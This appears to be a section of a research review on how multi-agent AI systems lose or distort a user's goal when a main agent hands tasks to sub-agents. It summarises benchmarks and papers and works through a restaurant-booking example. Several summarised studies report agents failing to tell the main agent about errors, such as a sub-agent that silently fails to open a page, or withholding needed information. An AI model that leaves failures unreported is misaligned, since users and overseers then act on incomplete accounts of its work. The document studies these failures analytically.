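The records also count complaints, whereas the experiments measure how likely an agent is to fail after a particular change. A rare change could still carry a high risk of failure each time it happens. Researchers could estimate that risk from *SWE-chat*, which includes the agents' tool calls and code changes. They would need to find messages in which a developer replaced or withdrew a requirement, then check whether the agent's next actions followed the new requirement or the old one, whether or not the developer complained.

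## What happens when a task is passed on to other agents

Users often speak to only one agent, the main agent, which divides the job and hands the parts to sub-agents. Papers usually call the main agent the orchestrator. Each sub-agent has its own context, works on its part and returns a result. Developers use this structure to run parts of a job in parallel, to limit which tools each agent can use, and to keep long search results out of the main conversation.

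A sub-agent may know nothing about the user except what the handoff contains. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns a mathematical theory into computer-checked proofs. Its sub-agents can't see the main agent's conversation and work only from the instructions, notes and files they receive. The design in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) passes the original task down with each subtask. This could help an agent notice a handoff that contradicts the request, but if the user has since changed their mind, the original task is out of date too.

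### How a guess becomes an instruction

Suppose the main agent in the restaurant booking can pass tasks to a search agent and a booking agent. At turn 6, the user asks for "the Italian place" at eight and doesn't mention the number of guests. The main agent guesses the restaurant and the number of guests, then tells the booking agent to reserve a table for two at Casa Nina on Friday at eight.

The gaps in the user's message are no longer visible, as with a mediator's rewritten request, so even a very capable booking agent has no reason to ask about them. The main agent could prevent this by asking the user first or by marking the restaurant and the number of guests as unconfirmed.

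A different problem occurs when the user changes a detail after the main agent has delegated a task. Suppose that after turn 2 the main agent sends the search agent to find vegan-friendly restaurants with a free table on Thursday. While the search is running, the user moves the dinner to Friday. The main agent's transcript now contains both days, but the search agent's contains only Thursday. The search agent therefore has no way to choose the right day, unlike a single agent that books Thursday by mistake with both days in its transcript.

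To prevent the error, the main agent has to remember that the search is running, recognise that it depends on the day, and correct or stop it. If the search agent has passed part of its work to a third agent, the search agent has to do the same for that part.

The main agent can also go wrong when the result comes back. The list for Thursday may arrive after the user has switched to Friday, so the newest text in the transcript is based on the older requirement. A model that favours recent text would then favour the wrong day.

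### Errors over several handoffs

Suppose that each handoff keeps the user's current intent intact with probability 0.95. The probability that it survives five handoffs in a row is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If each handoff had a 0.95 chance of preserving the user's goal, an illustrative figure rather than a measured one, each would look reliable. But after five handoffs, with no agent correcting earlier mistakes, the last agent would work on the wrong goal almost a quarter of the time.

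The multiplication assumes that failures are independent and that no later agent restores what an earlier one lost. The result changes considerably under other assumptions. In each row below, a handoff fails 5% of the time before any check.

| Assumption | Chance that the intent survives five handoffs |
|---|---|
| Independent failures, no checks | 77% |
| 3% of requests confuse the agents at every handoff, and the other failures are independent | 87% |
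| Independent failures, and a check at each handoff corrects 80% of them | 95% |
| Independent failures, and a check at each handoff corrects 20% of them | 82% |

Shared errors improve the result in the second row because the failures occur in the same few requests. But they also make checks less useful, since an agent that misreads the request in the same way will approve the mistake. A single check at the end can raise the 77% to 95%, as much as a check at every handoff, if it compares the planned booking with the user's own messages and corrects 80% of the errors before anyone pays a deposit.

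A main agent may hand work to several sub-agents at once rather than passing it down a chain. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for building personal agents, warns that the main agent's errors then reach all the sub-agents before anyone can detect them. If the main agent copies the wrong day into five handoffs, all five sub-agents will use that day, so their agreement is not evidence that it is right.

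### Failures in recorded runs

The best-known catalogue of failures in such systems is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. It has 14 kinds of failure and draws on 1,642 traces, or records of runs, from seven multi-agent systems. Five kinds bear on whether the agents share the user's goal:

| Failure | Share of all failures |
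|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | 0.85% |

In one example of withheld information, one agent operates a phone service and a second agent supervises the first. The phone agent doesn't tell the supervisor what kind of username the service requires, and the supervisor doesn't ask. They repeatedly try to log in, but they fail the task.

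Withheld information may account for more than 0.85% of failures in other systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems behind MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace, so an agent may be able to find information there that a handoff left out, unlike an agent that sees only the handoff. The traces also come from older models, such as GPT-4o. The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often handoffs go wrong or whether a single agent, which can also disobey a task specification, would have done better.

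Newer work looks at whether agents correct each other. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 failed debates with 500 that ended in a correct answer. In each debate, several agents answered the same question and revised their answers after reading the others'. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but the agents persisted in a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones.

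Part of this difference is inevitable, because debates in which the agents corrected their misunderstanding were more likely to end up in the successful group. Changing the set-up gives a more useful comparison. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions.

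Teams whose agents all ran the same model also failed more often to recover from errors, perhaps because they shared blind spots. All the agents in a debate see the original question, so these results don't measure what is lost in a handoff. But they suggest that a second agent is a weak safeguard unless it has something new to check against, such as the user's own messages.

### Handoffs in a simulated company

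In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested handoffs more directly with EntCollabBench, a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent has its own memory and can use only the tools for its role. A human resources agent, for example, has to ask an engineering agent to edit the company's code. The 300 tasks include updating records, arranging meetings and approving purchases.

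The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks, though individual agents did their own parts correctly much more often. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is coordination and passing on information, but the gap doesn't establish this. In the 160 ordinary workflow tasks, an average of four agents had to succeed, and individual DeepSeek agents succeeded 88.6% of the time (both figures are calculated from the results for each role). If their successes were independent, all four would succeed in about 62% of tasks. The actual figure was 61%, so independent failures by individual agents are enough to explain the gap.

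The records of individual runs are better evidence that handoffs go wrong. Yu and colleagues describe three kinds of failure:

- **Omitted handoff:** an agent in human resources should have asked a colleague to handle the emails and a meeting, but never did.
- **Incomplete handoff:** an agent asked a colleague to create or update a help article without including the text. The colleague asked for it, but the first agent ended the process without replying.
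- **Handoff in the wrong order:** an agent asked a tester to change a file on a branch, a separate copy of the code, before creating that branch. The tester failed, and the agent did not repeat the request once the branch existed.

In the incomplete handoff, the second agent was right to ask, but nobody answered. The researchers do not count how often each kind occurred.

An agent's success varied with its place in the chain. Across models, the agent that maintains help articles passed 64% of the tasks it received first and 46% of those that another agent received first. The two groups contain different tasks, so the handoff may not account for the whole difference.

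In longer workflows with three stages, the models had completed everything correctly through the first stage in 77.3% of cases, through the second in 61.4%, and through the third in only 24.5%. An agent that had made no errors so far therefore had a 79% chance of completing the second stage correctly but only a 40% chance of completing the third. The five-handoff calculation assumes a constant rate, so it would describe these workflows poorly.

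The last stage often combines an email, a calendar entry and a final handoff, and each can fail. In one run, Qwen3.5-122B sent the email and created the calendar entry, but then tried to update a help article without the tools to do so, instead of handing off the task. In another, GPT-5.4 created no calendar entry because it had entered an email address instead of the calendar's name. Only the first was a handoff failure. The simulated company never changes its request, so any requirement that goes missing still applies.

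### Wrong assumptions and unreported failures

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compares delegation with a single agent that does the same work. Four models received lists of simple questions, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. The single agent could search the web itself. In the delegated versions, the main agent could not search but could send questions to sub-agents that ran the same model. The sub-agents saw only the handoff, and the main agent saw only their final answers.

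When the facts were old enough for the models to have learned them in training, single agents and main agents that had to delegate every question both answered 77% correctly. With newer facts, single agents answered 75% correctly, but main agents answered only 66% correctly when they had to delegate and 64% when they could choose whether to.

In some handoffs, the main agent changed the question. One list of titles included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, but the request did not say that the titles were books. GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The sub-agent correctly reported that the song came out in 2015, so the user received the wrong year for the novel. As with the table for two, the user had left out a detail and the main agent filled it in.

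When GPT-5 handed off a task about a new book and specified what kind of work the title was, it was right only 4–6% of the time. Single agents also added wrong details to their searches, but they could compare their assumptions with the results and the original request. Forbidding such additions would also rule out helpful ones. In another case, the main agent correctly added the author's name, which helped the sub-agent find the right book.

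Information was also lost when sub-agents reported back to the main agent. When a web page wouldn't open, single agents still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% when the main agent had to delegate and 52% when it could choose whether to delegate. A single agent sees which page failed and can try another. In one delegated case, the main agent asked for data from the World Bank's website. The sub-agent couldn't open the page and didn't report this, and the main agent sent more requests that ran into the same problem.

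The difference of about 20 points may have other causes too. The pages failed on their own, so the affected items may have been harder in the delegated versions. Each sub-agent could also make only two searches and open only three pages per handoff, while a single agent could save searches on easy items and use them on difficult ones.

Telling sub-agents to report pages they couldn't open had mixed results. On recent growth figures, GPT-5's accuracy when it had to delegate rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it reached as a single agent. The accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73% to 64%. Either unreported failures explain only part of the loss, or the main agents made poor use of the reports.

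The experiment shows that information gets lost between agents, but it doesn't test how they handle a change in what the user wants, because the user's request stayed the same throughout.

### Questions that agents do not ask each other

An agent could sometimes repair an incomplete handoff by asking for what is missing. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents do this, using 32 kinds of puzzle. The researchers gave two agents half the information each and let them talk, then compared the pair's score with that of one agent that had all of it. The "collaboration tax" is the single agent's score minus the pair's.

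The weakest of the 11 models lost about half their score when they worked in pairs, and stronger models generally lost less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone on one of the three groups of puzzles.

In one failed run, two copies of GPT-4o-mini each had six clues about the occupants of four houses. They took turns sharing clues but never asked each other for a particular fact. After seven messages they agreed on an answer, but only one of its 12 details was right.

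The researchers looked for four faults in each failed run: unsupported claims, no specific question to the partner, no attempt to combine the two halves, and no independent check of the answer. Two-thirds of the failed runs had at least two of these. In 13.9%, the only fault was that neither agent asked a specific question, and no other fault occurred alone as often.

Adding four instructions, one against each fault, recovered about 38% of the loss. Without the instruction to ask questions, the other three recovered 18%. Both figures are uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so the benefit of that instruction is unclear.

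Handoffs may make agents even less likely to ask questions. In the puzzles, each agent knew that its partner held the other half of the information, but a booking agent that receives a complete-looking order for a table for two has no sign that anything is missing.

Developers can at least let sub-agents ask the main agent for help. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a sub-agent can pause, report its progress and any uncertainty, and ask the main agent to revise the task. This could have helped the agent that lacked the text of the help article. It would not help a search agent that is finding tables for Thursday, because it would see no sign in its work that the day has changed.

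### Requirements that no agent is responsible for

Some requirements apply only to the job as a whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose a balance between them.

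In the team version, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer. Teams usually caught fewer cases than a single agent running the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and 36 for Claude Opus 4.7, but about one for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, writing a program that recommends news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A model's results on one task therefore don't predict how well it will work in a team on another.

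The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only four points higher after the researchers controlled for these three behaviours.

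This analysis may overstate the effect. The language model that labelled the behaviours had access to the number of cases each program had missed, which could have influenced its labels despite an instruction to ignore the outcome. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The researchers also tried several changes to the team. The table gives the average gain from each on the sepsis task, in percentage points, over an unchanged team.

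| Change | More sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| A written safety specification that everyone receives | 15.2 |
| One agent responsible for the safety of the whole program | 26.4 |
| The specification and the responsible agent | 31.8 |

The manager wrote the specification before dividing the work. The specification alone helped some models more than others. It seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part, but it did not lead agents to test the finished program more often. The responsible agent could change any part of the program, so it could act on any problem it noticed. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

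A shared specification might also help a team keep to what a user wants by giving every agent the same list of requirements. But the sepsis result is only indirect evidence for this. The two goals conflicted, so a lower score means that a team favoured cost over safety, not necessarily that it misunderstood the request. The specification also stayed correct throughout the job. If a user moved a dinner to Friday and nobody updated the document, every agent would share the outdated requirement.

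### A change of mind after the handoff

These experiments measure how systems that delegate tasks handle a goal that stays fixed. They show that agents omit or distort details in handoffs, often fail to ask each other questions, and can neglect a requirement that applies to the whole job. None of them tests what happens when a user replaces or withdraws a requirement while sub-agents are working, and there may be no published test of this yet. Any conclusion about how a user's change of mind spreads through several agents is therefore an inference, partly from experiments with single agents.

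Those experiments suggest that delegation could reduce stale-intent errors when the user's change comes before the handoff and increase them when it comes afterwards. A sub-agent that starts after the change and receives a correct handoff is close to the single-turn condition, where agents do best. If the handoff mentions only Friday, the sub-agent never sees the outdated Thursday. But the main agent still works from the whole conversation, so it probably makes some of the same errors after a revision as a single agent does, and it can pass them on to every sub-agent.

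A direct test could give the same revision to a single agent and to a delegated system at three moments: before the handoff, while a sub-agent is working, and after it has returned its result. Before the handoff, the main agent only has to state the current intent correctly. During the work, it has to find the right sub-agent and correct it, and afterwards it has to decide whether the result is still usable.

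An intent tracker could supply the current requirements in all three cases, but it would also need to record which version each sub-agent had received. To judge finished work, the main agent would need to know what each result depended on, as in Chowdhury's travel tasks. If a sub-agent returns only a list of vegan-friendly restaurants, the main agent can't tell that the search covered only places with a free table on Thursday.
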